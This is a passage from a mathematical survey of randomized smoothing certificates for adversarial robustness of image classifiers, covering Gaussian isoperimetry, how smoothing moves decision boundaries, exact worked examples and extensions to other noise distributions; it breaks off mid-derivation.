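As t goes to 0, v goes to +∞ where a·x > c and to −∞ where a·x < c, so the base classifier is a half-space classifier except on a set of volume zero. For every other base classifier, the probit value changes at a rate below 1/σ at every input. The optimisation proof gives the same half-space at each input, so the two proofs have the same extremal case and the same constant.

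### The link to Gaussian isoperimetry

The function I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which limits the gradient of a smoothed probability, was known in analysis long before randomized smoothing. It is the solution to the Gaussian isoperimetric problem, which is to find the smallest possible boundary of a region of fixed size. The size of a region is the probability that a standard Gaussian vector falls in it, and each piece of boundary is weighted by the Gaussian density there. Bouyrie (2017), in *Rigidity phenomenons for an infinite dimension diffusion operator*, recounts that Borell, and independently Sudakov and Tsirelson, solved the problem in the mid-1970s. A region of probability p has boundary measure at least I(p), and half-spaces attain this minimum.

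The smoothing bound has the same function on the other side of the inequality. Measure distance in units of σ around x, and let A be the region where the base classifier returns the class. The divergence theorem expresses σ∇p(x) as an integral over the boundary of A, in which each piece contributes its Gaussian density times a unit vector pointing into A. The boundary measure is the same integral without the unit vectors. Therefore

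σ|∇p(x)| ≤ I(p(x)) ≤ boundary measure of A.

For a half-space, all the unit vectors point the same way, and the three quantities are equal. In the interval example at x = 1, the boundary points at 1 and 0 have densities 0.399 and 0.054, and their unit vectors point in opposite directions. The three quantities are 0.345, 0.398 and 0.453.

The isoperimetric inequality also limits how robust the base classifier can be. If the base classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of an image, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. With two classes, 2.33σ is also the certified radius of the smoothed classifier at that image. So an attacker who perturbs each noisy copy separately by up to this distance could make the base classifier err on at least half of them, even though the smoothed prediction is provably stable within the same distance.

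### The inequality in analysis before 2019

Bobkov gave the isoperimetric theorem a form that applies to functions as well as regions. For a locally Lipschitz f with values between 0 and 1, and averages taken over a standard Gaussian vector Z,

I(E[f(Z)]) ≤ E[√(I(f(Z))² + |∇f(Z)|²)].

According to Bouyrie, Bobkov proved this inequality first on a two-point space, then on the corners of a cube in any dimension, and then used the central limit theorem to get the Gaussian case. The inequality compares averages over the whole Gaussian distribution and does not involve Φ⁻¹ of a heat flow.

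Ledoux and Bakry (1997), in *Lévy-Gromov's isoperimetric inequality for an infinite dimensional diffusion generator*, studied the isoperimetric problem for diffusions on general spaces. According to Bouyrie, their idea was to let f evolve under the diffusion and show that the right-hand side of Bobkov's inequality never increases. Carlen and Kerce later rewrote the rate of decrease in terms of Φ⁻¹ of the evolving function. In flat space with Gaussian weight, the decrease is then controlled by |D²v|², the same term that decides equality in the proof above. Carlen and Kerce used this term to show that half-spaces are the only regions with the smallest boundary.

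Bouyrie credits Ledoux and Bakry with a reverse isoperimetric inequality as well. In the notation of smoothing it reads

σ²|∇p(x)|² ≤ I(p(x))² − (E[I(f(x + δ))])².

If the base classifier outputs labels, the last term is zero because I(0) = I(1) = 0. Taking square roots then gives the gradient bound of the optimisation proof. Bouyrie adds that Φ⁻¹ of the diffused function is Lipschitz by the chain rule. The Lipschitz lemma was therefore in print two years before Salman and colleagues proved it for smoothed classifiers, and the underlying inequality goes back to the 1990s if Bouyrie's attribution is right. Salman and colleagues call the smoothness of a Weierstrass transform classical, but they prove the probit bound from first principles and don't mention the isoperimetric work. Neither Bouyrie's statement nor the reverse inequality concerns classifiers or certified radii.

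In flat space the reverse inequality has a short proof that needs no maximum principle. Take f between ε and 1 − ε as before, and split the noise of variance t into two parts. Applying the part with variance t − s produces a function g = u(·, t − s). Then average I(g) over the part with variance s:

F(s) = E[I(g(x + √s Z))].

At s = 0 this equals I(p(x)), and at s = t it equals E[I(f(x + δ))].

1. Because I·I″ = −1, the heat equation gives F′ = −½E[|∇g|²/I(g)], with g and its gradient evaluated at x + √s Z.
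2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[|∇g|²/I(g)] ≥ (E|∇g|)²/F.
3. Averaging the gradient of g over the remaining noise gives ∇p(x), so E|∇g| ≥ |∇p(x)|.

These steps show that the derivative of F², which is 2FF′, is at most −|∇p(x)|². Integrating this bound from s = 0 to s = t gives the inequality.

The subtracted term tightens the bound on the gradient when the base classifier outputs scores strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if every score is either 0.1 or 0.9 and p(x) = 0.5, the bound falls from 0.399/σ to 0.358/σ. The subtracted term also gives the constant 1/√(σ² + 1/L²) found earlier, since I(f) ≥ |∇f|/L when Φ⁻¹(f) is L-Lipschitz.

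Two weaker inequalities come from the same method, and for these Bouyrie refers to the monograph by Bakry, Gentil and Ledoux on diffusion operators. For a base classifier that outputs labels, the reverse Poincaré inequality becomes

|∇p| ≤ √(p(1 − p))/σ.

The reverse logarithmic Sobolev inequality, applied to the error probability q = 1 − p, becomes

|∇q| ≤ q√(2 ln(1/q))/σ.

Bouyrie's printed constant is missing the 2 under the square root. A half-space classifier with q = 0.01 has gradient 0.0267/σ, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.0215/σ, so the 2 cannot be left out. Each inequality gives a certified radius through the margin lemma, once the classifier's output is rescaled so that the bound on its gradient is constant. The table is for two classes.

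| p_A | Reverse Poincaré | Reverse logarithmic Sobolev | Reverse isoperimetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93σ | 0.97σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.99 | 1.37σ | 1.86σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.9999 | 1.55σ | 3.11σ | 3.72σ |

The radius from the Poincaré version cannot exceed 1.57σ. The logarithmic version gives a radius that grows without limit, like the probit radius, but is about σ/2 smaller for confident predictions.

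Bouyrie states the reverse inequalities for probability spaces, so they apply to space with a Gaussian weight but not to space with its usual volume, which is infinite in total. The diffusion in the Gaussian-weighted space shrinks the input by a factor e^(−s) and adds noise of variance σ² = 1 − e^(−2s). Bouyrie's theorem bounds the squared slope of the diffused function's probit value by 1/(e^(2s) − 1). Undoing the shrinkage multiplies this bound by e^(2s), which gives 1/(1 − e^(−2s)) = 1/σ². A change of units extends the result to values of σ above 1.

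The theorem also holds on curved spaces. The Laplacian of w gains one extra term, and if the curvature is at least κ, the comparison equation becomes W′ = −κW − W², whose solution is κ/(e^(κt) − 1). This bound falls faster than 1/t when κ is positive, but stays above |κ| when κ is negative, however much noise one adds.

### How smoothing moves decision boundaries

The Lipschitz bound limits how steeply a smoothed probability can change, but it does not determine where the probability crosses one half. With two classes, the smoothed classifier's decision boundary lies at that crossing. Smoothing moves the base classifier's boundary if it is curved but leaves it in place if it is flat, because noisy copies of a point on a flat boundary are equally likely to land on either side.

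To see by how much, take a point on the boundary of class A and let s be the height above it, measured outwards from A. Near that point, A consists approximately of the points whose height is below −½Σκᵢyᵢ², where the yᵢ are coordinates along the boundary and the κᵢ are its principal curvatures, positive where A bulges outwards. An input at height s therefore gives a noisy copy in A when

s + δ₀ < −½Σκᵢδᵢ²,

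where δ₀ is the component of the noise in the outward direction and the δᵢ are the components along the boundary. The right-hand side averages −½σ²H, where H is the mean curvature, here the sum of the κᵢ. If the right-hand side varies by much less than σ from one noise sample to the next, then

p_A ≈ Φ(−(s + ½σ²H)/σ).

This equals one half at s = −σ²H/2, so the boundary moves inwards by about σ²/2 times its mean curvature. Where A is concave, H is negative and the boundary moves outwards. At a saddle, the positive and negative curvatures partly cancel.

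Numerical analysts use this effect in the Merriman–Bence–Osher scheme to simulate a surface that moves by mean curvature. They smooth the indicator function of a region, threshold the result at one half, and repeat from the new region. A smoothed two-class classifier performs one step of this scheme, usually with far more noise than a numerical analyst would choose. Because the scheme turns probabilities back into labels between rounds, the noise variances of successive rounds do not simply add up.

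In high dimensions, a boundary that curves only slightly in each direction can still move a long way, because H sums the curvature over all directions along the boundary. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, which has 3,072 pixel values, suppose the boundary has a radius of curvature of 768 in every direction. The mean curvature H is then about 4, and smoothing with σ = 0.5 moves the boundary by 0.5, a full standard deviation of the noise.

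At a sharp corner the curvature is infinite, so the formula does not apply. But a corner looks the same at every magnification, so doubling σ doubles the distance the boundary recedes. If A is a quarter of the plane, the smoothed boundary crosses the diagonal 0.77σ from the corner.

A region that is bounded in every direction disappears once σ is large enough. For images this happens at ordinary noise levels. Suppose a class region contained only valid images, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. At σ = 0.5, a noisy pixel value stays in that range with probability at most 0.683, so all 3,072 values stay in range with probability at most about 10⁻⁵⁰⁹, and the smoothed classifier would never return the class. To remain after smoothing, a class region has to extend far beyond the valid images, to inputs that are absent from a network's training data unless noise is added.

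In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) looked for this shrinkage in trained networks by measuring accuracy separately for each class. To isolate the effect of smoothing, they smoothed networks that had been trained without noise, so the base classifier stayed the same as σ changed. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, the unsmoothed network's accuracy was 78% in its worst class and 96% in its best. At σ = 0.25, at least eight classes had an accuracy of 0, while the best had 72%. At σ = 0.5, at least eight were again at 0 and the best reached 98%, so the smoothed classifier put nearly everything into one or two classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, at least three quarters of the classes had an accuracy of 0 at σ = 0.5.

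They had earlier tested CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy images, as is usual with smoothing, using the same σ for training and smoothing. The losses are smaller, but the classes still diverge. The average radius over all images counts a misclassified image as having radius zero.

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
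| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The experiment with fixed networks gives cleaner evidence that smoothing itself removes class regions. In the experiment with noisy training, the base classifier changes along with σ, and heavy noise also hides the details that separate similar classes, so shrinking regions may account for only part of the widening gap. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that training on noise cannot be relied on to fix the problem, because it minimises the average loss on single noisy copies, whereas the smoothed classifier takes a vote over many of them. One cannot use σ²H/2 to predict the losses in either experiment, since the tests measure accuracy and not curvature. The noise is also long compared with the scale on which a network's boundary may bend; at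 σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has length 14.

Their theory uses a more generous definition of a class region than the threshold of one half. With c classes, a class can win only if its smoothed probability is at least 1/c, so they count every such input as part of the smoothed region. The approximation for p_A puts the edge of this enlarged region at

s = σΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/c) − σ²H/2.

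With ten classes, a flat edge moves outwards by 1.28σ under this definition, and the region shrinks only where H exceeds 2.56/σ. This makes shrinkage harder to prove, but if even the enlarged region is smaller than the original, the smoothed classifier's true region must be smaller too.

Certificates remain valid when a class's region shrinks, but if an image from that class ends up in a neighbouring class's region, its certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays wrong within the certified radius.

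## Classifiers that can be computed exactly: where the bound is attained and where it is loose

For a few base classifiers, the class regions are simple enough that the smoothed probability has a formula. We can compare three distances from the same input: the certified radius, the distance to the smoothed classifier's decision boundary (the true radius), and the distance to the base classifier's boundary. The certified radius never exceeds the true radius, but can be much smaller. The distance to the base boundary does not reliably indicate either, because smoothing can move the boundary. Probabilities below are exact except where sampling is mentioned.

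### One half-space

Suppose the base classifier returns A where a·x > c, with a a unit vector, and B everywhere else. Only the component of the noise along a matters, so

p_A(x) = Φ((a·x − c)/σ), and Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) = (a·x − c)/σ.

The probit value is linear in x, with slope exactly 1/σ. For an input on A's side, σ times the probit value is the certified radius, a·x − c, which is the distance from x to the plane. Smoothing does not move a flat boundary, so the certified radius equals the distance to both the original and the smoothed boundary, at every input and for every σ. Cohen and colleagues prove this for two-class linear classifiers in an appendix.

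The exact radius is known for a half-space, so we can also see how much sampling reduces it. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) finds that with σ = 1, the sampled radius stops growing at a distance of roughly 4, while the exact radius keeps growing with the distance. With 100,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error, the limit is 3.8σ. An input at distance 1 from the plane typically gets a radius of 0.985 if σ = 1. If σ = 0.1, it gets only 0.38, which is the limit for that σ. If σ = 10, it gets about 0.88, because p_A is then close to one half and a small error in p_A changes the radius a lot.

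### Two parallel half-spaces

A base classifier with two parallel boundaries shows that the margin lemma needs its factor of 2. Let u be a unit vector, and measure position along u from the input x. Class A fills everything up to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), class B fills everything beyond −σΦ⁻¹(p_B), and other classes share the strip between them. If the input moves a distance s towards B, the probit values become

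Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ for A, and Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s/σ for B.

Class A's Φ⁻¹-transformed probability falls at the full rate of 1/σ while class B's rises at the same rate, so the gap between them closes at a rate of 2/σ. The two values meet at distance s = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is the certified radius R. Dividing the initial gap by the Lipschitz constant L = 1/σ instead of 2L would double this distance and make the certificate false.

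In the earlier example with p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.2, A's half-space ends 0.524σ from the input and B's begins at 0.842σ. The smoothed classifier's tie between A and B is halfway between these boundaries, at 0.683σ. The base classifier returns a third class there, but the smoothed classifier switches directly from A to B because the strip between the half-spaces is only 0.32σ wide. The strip would have to be at least 0.86σ wide for the third class to win anywhere.

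The two half-spaces must not overlap, which requires p_A + p_B ≤ 1. Exact probabilities always satisfy this because the probabilities of all classes add up to 1, but confidence limits may not. Suppose sampling gives a lower limit of 0.7 for A and, separately, an upper limit of 0.4 for B. The formula gives a radius of 0.389σ, but no base classifier can have both probabilities, so none changes its smoothed prediction just beyond that distance. Since A has at least 0.7, B can have at most 0.3, and replacing 0.4 with 0.3 raises the radius to 0.524σ. Cohen and colleagues call the condition mild for this reason. When p_A + p_B = 1, the strip between the half-spaces disappears and the example becomes a single half-space.

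The construction also works when A has less than half the probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the radius based on both probabilities can be positive there, whereas σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is not. If p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, for example, the input lies 0.253σ outside A's half-space, and R is 0.514σ. The strip holds the remaining probability of 0.5. Since B is the runner-up, no class in the strip may have more than 0.1, so at least five classes must share it.

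Unlike the single half-space, this example need not reach the bound at every input. If the input in the example with p_A = 0.7 moves 2σ deeper into A and one class fills the strip, that class becomes the runner-up because it is nearer to the input than B. The certified radius is then 2.61σ, but the true radius is 2.68σ because the strip is too narrow for its class ever to win.

### A slab

Now let A be a slab, the region between two parallel planes, with B on both sides. If the planes are 2σ from the centre, the smoothed probability there is

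p_A = Φ(2) − Φ(−2) = 0.9545,

and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.9545) = 1.69σ. To find the true radius, move the input a distance s towards one plane and solve

Φ(2 − s/σ) − Φ(−2 − s/σ) = ½.

The solution is 1.9999σ. The certificate thus misses 0.31σ, about 15% of the true radius.

The bound is loose for the slab because the errors lie on both sides. A noisy copy falls outside the slab with probability 0.0455, split equally between the two sides. The certificate must also hold for a half-space classifier with the same p_A, whose errors all lie on one side and whose boundary is only 1.69σ away. In the slab, moving towards one plane increases the errors beyond that plane and decreases those beyond the other. These effects cancel at the centre, so the probit value has slope zero there.

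The loss shrinks quickly away from the centre. At 1σ from the centre, the true radius is 1.000σ and the certified radius is 0.994σ, because the farther plane contributes almost no errors. The width of the slab affects the loss more, as these values at the centre show.

| Half-width of the slab | p_A | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7σ | 0.516 | 0.04σ | 0.27σ |
| 1σ | 0.683 | 0.48σ | 0.93σ |
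| 2σ | 0.954 | 1.69σ | 2.00σ |
| 3σ | 0.997 | 2.78σ | 3.00σ |

The 1σ row describes the interval used as an example throughout the earlier sections. If the half-width is below 0.674σ, p_A is less than one half even at the centre, so the smoothed classifier never returns A.

A trained classifier can behave similarly. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* plots certified radii for the Swiss Roll, a two-dimensional data set where one class lies between arms of the other. In many places the certified circles of the two classes nearly touch across the decision boundary. Neither circle can cross the smoothed boundary, so both radii must be almost exact where the circles nearly touch. The certificates have more room to grow near the middle of the enclosed class, and there, using the gradient as well gives noticeably larger radii.

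Exchanging the two classes makes the bound as loose as it can be. Let B be a slab of half-width 0.67σ and let A be everything else. At the centre of the slab, p_A is 0.503 and the certified radius is 0.007σ. But an interval of fixed width holds the most Gaussian probability when it is centred on the input, so moving the input cannot raise B's probability above 0.497. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A everywhere, and the true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to prove that the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero when the true radius is infinite. With 100,000 samples, their procedure would usually abstain at the centre, because 0.503 is too close to one half.

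### A ball in many dimensions

The slab is the same problem in every dimension, because only one component of the noise affects it. A ball involves all of them. Let A be a ball of radius σ√d around the input, with B outside, and take d = 3072, as for a 32-by-32 colour image. At the centre,

p_A = P(‖δ‖² ≤ dσ²) = 0.5034,

which is the probability that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom is at most d. The certified radius is 0.0085σ.

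If the input moves a distance s from the centre, the squared distance of a noisy copy from the centre, in units of σ², follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with median close to d − ⅔ + s²/σ². The smoothed probability is one half when the median equals d, so the smoothed boundary lies at s ≈ σ√(2/3) = 0.82σ. The base boundary is 55.4σ from the centre. The certified radius is therefore about a hundredth of the true radius, and the true radius is about a seventieth of the distance to the base boundary.

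Smoothing itself moves the boundary from 55.4σ to 0.82σ, and no certificate could undo this shrinkage. (The curvature formula from the previous section predicts a move of only 27.7σ because it assumes that the boundary moves a short way.) Separately, the smoothed classifier still returns A between 0.0085σ and 0.82σ, but the certificate fails to prove it.

Both effects follow from the geometry of Gaussian noise in many dimensions. The noise vector has a nearly constant length of 55.4σ, with a spread of about 0.7σ, so the noisy copies lie close to the surface of the ball, about half of them inside. Almost all of the noise is perpendicular to any given direction, so moving the input by 1σ increases a copy's typical distance from the centre by only 0.009σ, and p_A hardly changes. If the region were a half-space, which the certificate has to allow for, the same move would shift every copy 1σ towards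 the boundary.

With σ = 0.5, this ball has radius 27.7 and is centred on a uniform mid-grey image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is the smallest ball containing every valid image. The base classifier returns A for all valid images, yet the smoothed classifier returns A only for those within 0.41 of uniform grey, a root-mean-square deviation of about two levels out of 255. With slightly more noise, the smoothed classifier never returns A. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that this must happen by σ = 0.707, but the exact calculation puts the threshold just above 0.50, so their theorem is correct but not tight. Their own numerical results suggest the same: for a ball of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, the theorem guarantees that the class has vanished above σ = 0.2, while they find that it vanishes at 0.141.

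The loss is large only partly because p_A is so close to one half. We can see this by enlarging the ball slightly while keeping the input at the centre.

| Radius of the ball | p_A | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.4σ | 0.503 | 0.0085σ | 0.82σ |
| 56.4σ | 0.922 | 1.42σ | 10.6σ |
| 58.4σ | 0.99999 | 4.21σ | 18.5σ |

Even when p_A is 0.99999, the certificate misses more than three quarters of the true radius.

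In principle, less noise solves the problem, because with the ball fixed, both the certified radius and the true radius approach the distance to the base boundary as σ goes to zero. In practice, the certified radius is estimated from samples, and with 100,000 samples it can't exceed 3.8σ. The best choice of σ then certifies about 6.6% of the distance to the base boundary. Certifying half of that distance would require showing that a noisy copy leaves the ball with probability below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

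Mohapatra and colleagues also study cones, with the input on the axis. In 25 dimensions, they find that the certified radius is at most 84% of the distance to the base boundary when the cone's sides make an angle of 80 degrees with the axis, and at most 49% when the angle is 10 degrees. These maxima must also reflect a limit on p_A, since the ratio would approach 100% as σ shrinks if the probabilities were exact. Limiting the certified radius to 3.8σ gives about 50% for the 10-degree cone, close to their figure.

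### Two meanings of "tight"

The radius of Cohen and colleagues, which researchers call tight, is the largest that can be certified from p_A alone. For example, a half-space whose boundary is 1.69σ from the input and a slab of half-width 2σ centred on the input both have p_A = 0.9545. A certificate computed from p_A alone must give both the same radius, and any radius above 1.69σ would be false for the half-space. The slab therefore gets 1.69σ too, although its true radius is 2.00σ. A p_A of about 0.503 can correspond to a true radius of less than 0.01σ for a half-space, 0.82σ for the ball, and infinity for the region outside a slab.

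*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) calls certificates of this kind "information-limited". They must hold for every function that assigns at least a given probability to one outcome and at most a given probability to another. The paper studies attackers who tamper with training data. For Gaussian noise added to that data, the paper's best information-limited certificate reduces to the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

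A certificate can also be tight for one particular classifier, meaning that some perturbation just beyond the certified radius changes that classifier's prediction. Cohen and colleagues separate the two meanings in a footnote. To show tightness given the information, one fixes a perturbation longer than R and looks for a base classifier whose smoothed prediction it changes, whereas to show tightness for a particular classifier, one fixes the base classifier and looks for the perturbation. The certificate is tight in this stricter sense for the half-space at every input, but not for the ball or the slab at their centres.

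The order of these steps also matters for directions, because the worst-case base classifier differs for each direction of perturbation. A half-space's boundary is at distance R in only one direction. At 60 degrees to that direction, the boundary is 2R away, and moving directly away from the boundary never changes the prediction. The certified region is a ball because the certificate must hold for half-spaces facing every direction.

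*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) defines the stricter standard as a perfect certificate, which is the lowest smoothed probability that the given classifier reaches under perturbations of length up to ε. The paper measures the loss of an ordinary certificate as the gap between this value and the certificate's lower bound on the probability.

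### From examples to trained networks

The exact examples prove that the certified radius can equal the true radius, and that the ratio of certified to true radius has no positive lower bound that holds for all classifiers. How often a network's certified radius is exact or loose depends on the shape of its class regions around real images, and these calculations don't constrain that shape.

Ettedgui and colleagues tried to bridge this gap with a theorem and an experiment, using noise drawn uniformly from a ball instead of Gaussian noise. In the theorem, the input is at the tip of a cone that belongs to the other class. The loss grows as the cone gets narrower, and for the narrowest cones it approaches its maximum of 1 as the dimension increases. In 3,072 dimensions, for a perturbation a tenth as long as the radius of the noise ball, the certificate guarantees a probability of 0.006 when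 the true value is almost 1. This extreme case does not carry over to Gaussian noise. Uniform noise never leaves its ball, so the certificate has to hold even if everything outside belongs to the other class. Gaussian noise can reach any point, and as the cone narrows to nothing, p_A approaches 1 and the certified radius grows without limit.

The experiment uses a test that does not require knowing the boundary. If a certificate from uniform noise is exact, the smoothed probability must fall as the radius of the noise ball increases, so a rise means the certificate is too small. Ettedgui and colleagues applied this test to three CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise, comparing the training radius with one larger by 0.05. The probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images.

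This is evidence that loose certificates are common on real images, but it is weaker than it looks. A rise proves that there is some loss, but not how large it is. When the two probabilities are almost equal, sampling error alone would make about half of the comparisons show a rise. The test can also miss large losses. At the centre of a ball-shaped class region, the probability falls once the noise extends beyond the region, just as it would for a tight certificate, yet the calculation with Gaussian noise shows that a certificate can lose a lot there.

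## Further theorems from the same inequality: other noise, varying noise and real-valued outputs

The certificates so far assume Gaussian noise of one fixed size and perturbations measured in the L2 norm. Deriving a certified radius from a bounded rate of change requires neither assumption, so other kinds of noise and other norms give certificates in the same way.

### An integral formula for the radius

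Choose a norm, and suppose that moving the input a short distance s in that norm changes the smoothed probability p by at most ψ(p)·s. Then p can fall from q to q − dq only over a distance of at least dq/ψ(q). With two classes, the prediction can change only once p has fallen to one half, so the certified radius is

R = ∫ dq/ψ(q), from ½ to p.

For Gaussian noise and L2 distance, the optimisation proof gives ψ(q) = φ(Φ⁻¹(q))/σ. The reciprocal 1/ψ is σ times the derivative of Φ⁻¹, so integrating it from ½ to p gives σΦ⁻¹(p) − σΦ⁻¹(½) = σΦ⁻¹(p), the familiar radius. For other noise, the integral of 1/ψ replaces the probit value. The smoothed probability, transformed by this integral, changes at a rate of at most 1, and the transformed values can be used in the margin lemma when there are several classes.

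Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove this formula and present it as a generalization of the proof by Salman and colleagues. To find ψ, they write the noise density as a constant times e^(−V(δ)). Stein's formula then becomes

u·∇p(x) = E[f(x + δ) u·∇V(δ)],

and the steepest base classifier again returns the class on the noise vectors with the largest u·∇V(δ). The direction u ranges over vectors of length 1 in the chosen norm. Because the expression is linear in u, only the corners of that unit ball matter.

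Laplace noise makes a short example. Its density is proportional to exp(−‖δ‖₁/λ), where the L1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The corners of the L1 ball are the coordinate directions, and along each of them u·∇V is either 1/λ or −1/λ, with equal probability. If p is above one half, the steepest classifier takes all the noise vectors with the positive value and fills the rest of its budget with negative ones. This gives ψ(p) = (1 − p)/λ, and the integral is

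R = λ ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

Unlike the Gaussian radius, the radius from this formula is not always the largest possible. Yang and colleagues point out that for general noise the formula is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations and may otherwise underestimate the radius. They compared it with exact Neyman–Pearson radii for a noise density that decays exponentially with L2 length. The formula gave slightly smaller radii in 2 and 4 dimensions, but in 32 and 1,024 dimensions the two plotted curves were indistinguishable.

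### Uniform noise and L1 distance

Uniform noise adds an independent number between −λ and λ to each coordinate. Its density jumps at the edges, so it has no gradient to put into the formula above, but a direct argument bounds the rate of change. The noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. If x moves by v, with no coordinate changing by more than 2λ, the share of the new cube that lies outside the old one is

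1 − ∏(1 − |vᵢ|/(2λ)) ≤ ‖v‖₁/(2λ).

The base classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so p cannot change by more than this share. It is therefore 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in the L1 norm, ψ is constant, and the radius is

R = 2λ(p − ½).

With several classes, the margin lemma gives the certificate λ(p_A − p_B). Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, credit it to Lee and colleagues (2019), who stated it for two classes.

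For uniform noise, the raw probability needs no transformation. A half-space attains the bound if its boundary crosses the cube and is perpendicular to a coordinate axis. The radius cannot exceed λ, even if p = 1, because the noise stays inside the cube and p does not depend on how the base classifier behaves outside it.

The next table compares the three kinds of noise for L1 perturbations, where σ is the standard deviation of each noise coordinate. The Gaussian L2 radius also holds for L1 because a vector's L2 length is never larger than its L1 length.

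| p | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35σ | 0.25σ | 0.16σ |
| 0.9 | 1.39σ | 1.28σ | 1.14σ |
| 0.99 | 1.70σ | 2.33σ | 2.77σ |
| 0.999 | 1.73σ | 3.09σ | 4.39σ |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius up to p ≈ 0.93 and the smallest for very confident predictions. It still performed best in experiments by Yang and colleagues, who trained networks at a range of noise levels and took the highest certified accuracy at each L1 radius. On ImageNet, uniform noise reached 49% at radius 1 and 25% at radius 4, compared with 40% and 14% for Laplace noise. On CIFAR-10, it reached 59% and 18%, compared with 39% and 3%. Because they could pick a new noise level for each radius, the cap at λ mattered less than one would expect from the table.

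They also prove that, among symmetric noise densities whose level sets have the same volumes, the density with cubic level sets has the smallest ψ(½) for L1 perturbations. For L2 perturbations, the best level sets are balls. The theorem covers only inputs that the smoothed classifier barely gets right. For confident predictions, the evidence comes from experiments, in which other noise with cubic level sets matched uniform noise but did not beat it.

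Changing the noise helps much less if an attacker may change every pixel by a small amount. Such changes are measured in the L∞ norm, the largest change to any one coordinate. A perturbation with L∞ length r can have L2 length r√d in d dimensions, so the Gaussian radius shrinks to σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this allows a change of 5 levels out of 255 per pixel value on a CIFAR-10 image, and less than one level on a photograph with 150,000 pixel values. Yang and colleagues prove that no other noise, even noise that varies with the input, improves on the factor 1/√d by more than a constant factor if the certificate uses only class probabilities and smoothing leaves well-separated inputs distinguishable.

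Levine and Feizi get the same Lipschitz constant as uniform noise without adding noise. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and λ ≥ ½, they draw a split point for each pixel uniformly between 0 and 2λ, then replace the pixel value with the midpoint of whichever part of the interval from 0 to 1 contains it. If the split point is above 1, every value becomes ½ and the pixel carries no information. Two images x and x + v give the same result unless a split point falls between their values at some pixel. This has probability at most the sum of |vᵢ|/(2λ) over the pixels, so p is again 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in L1.

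The split points need not be independent for these probabilities to be added, so a single random number can determine all of them. Image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, which leaves 2λ·255 distinguishable positions for that number, or 1,020 if λ = 2. Running the base classifier on every position gives p exactly, which removes the sampling error that limits every radius in the standard procedure. Levine and Feizi report substantially larger L1 certificates than with uniform noise.

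### Gaussian noise with a different size in each direction

Now let the noise be Gaussian with a general covariance matrix Σ, so that it may be large in some directions and small in others. Change coordinates to z = Σ^(−1/2)x. In the new coordinates the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, so the gradient of the probit value has length at most 1. Translating that gradient back to the original coordinates gives

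‖Σ^(1/2)∇Φ⁻¹(p(x))‖ ≤ 1.

Along a perturbation v, the probit value changes at a rate of v·∇Φ⁻¹(p), which is the product of Σ^(−1/2)v and Σ^(1/2)∇Φ⁻¹(p). It therefore changes by at most ‖Σ^(−1/2)v‖ in total, and the argument of the margin lemma certifies every v with

√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

These perturbations fill an ellipsoid that is longest in the direction where the noise is largest. In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) derive this region from the Lipschitz property. They note that others had obtained a similar result by extending the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

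Suppose the noise in two dimensions has standard deviations 0.25 and 1, and that p_A = 0.9 with two classes. The certified ellipse then has half-axes of 0.32 and 1.28. For the same p_A, noise of 0.5 in both directions would certify a disc of radius 0.64, which has the same area as the ellipse. The largest disc inside the ellipse has a radius of only 0.32, so the uneven noise is worse by the usual L2 measure. Uneven noise can help when the class region is long in one direction, because p_A can then stay high even with large noise in that direction.

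The long direction differs from one image to the next, so a Σ that suits one image may do badly on another. Eiras and colleagues therefore choose Σ separately for each input. They maximize the volume of the ellipsoid while keeping the largest ball inside it at least as large as the best one they can get with equal noise in all directions.

### Noise that depends on the input

Choosing the noise separately for each input breaks the certificate, even for ordinary noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. Let F(x, σ) be the probit value at x under noise σ, and let σ(x) be the noise chosen at x. The radius formula for two classes then uses H(x) = σ(x)F(x, σ(x)). By the product and chain rules,

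∇H = σ∇F + (F + σ ∂F/∂σ)∇σ,

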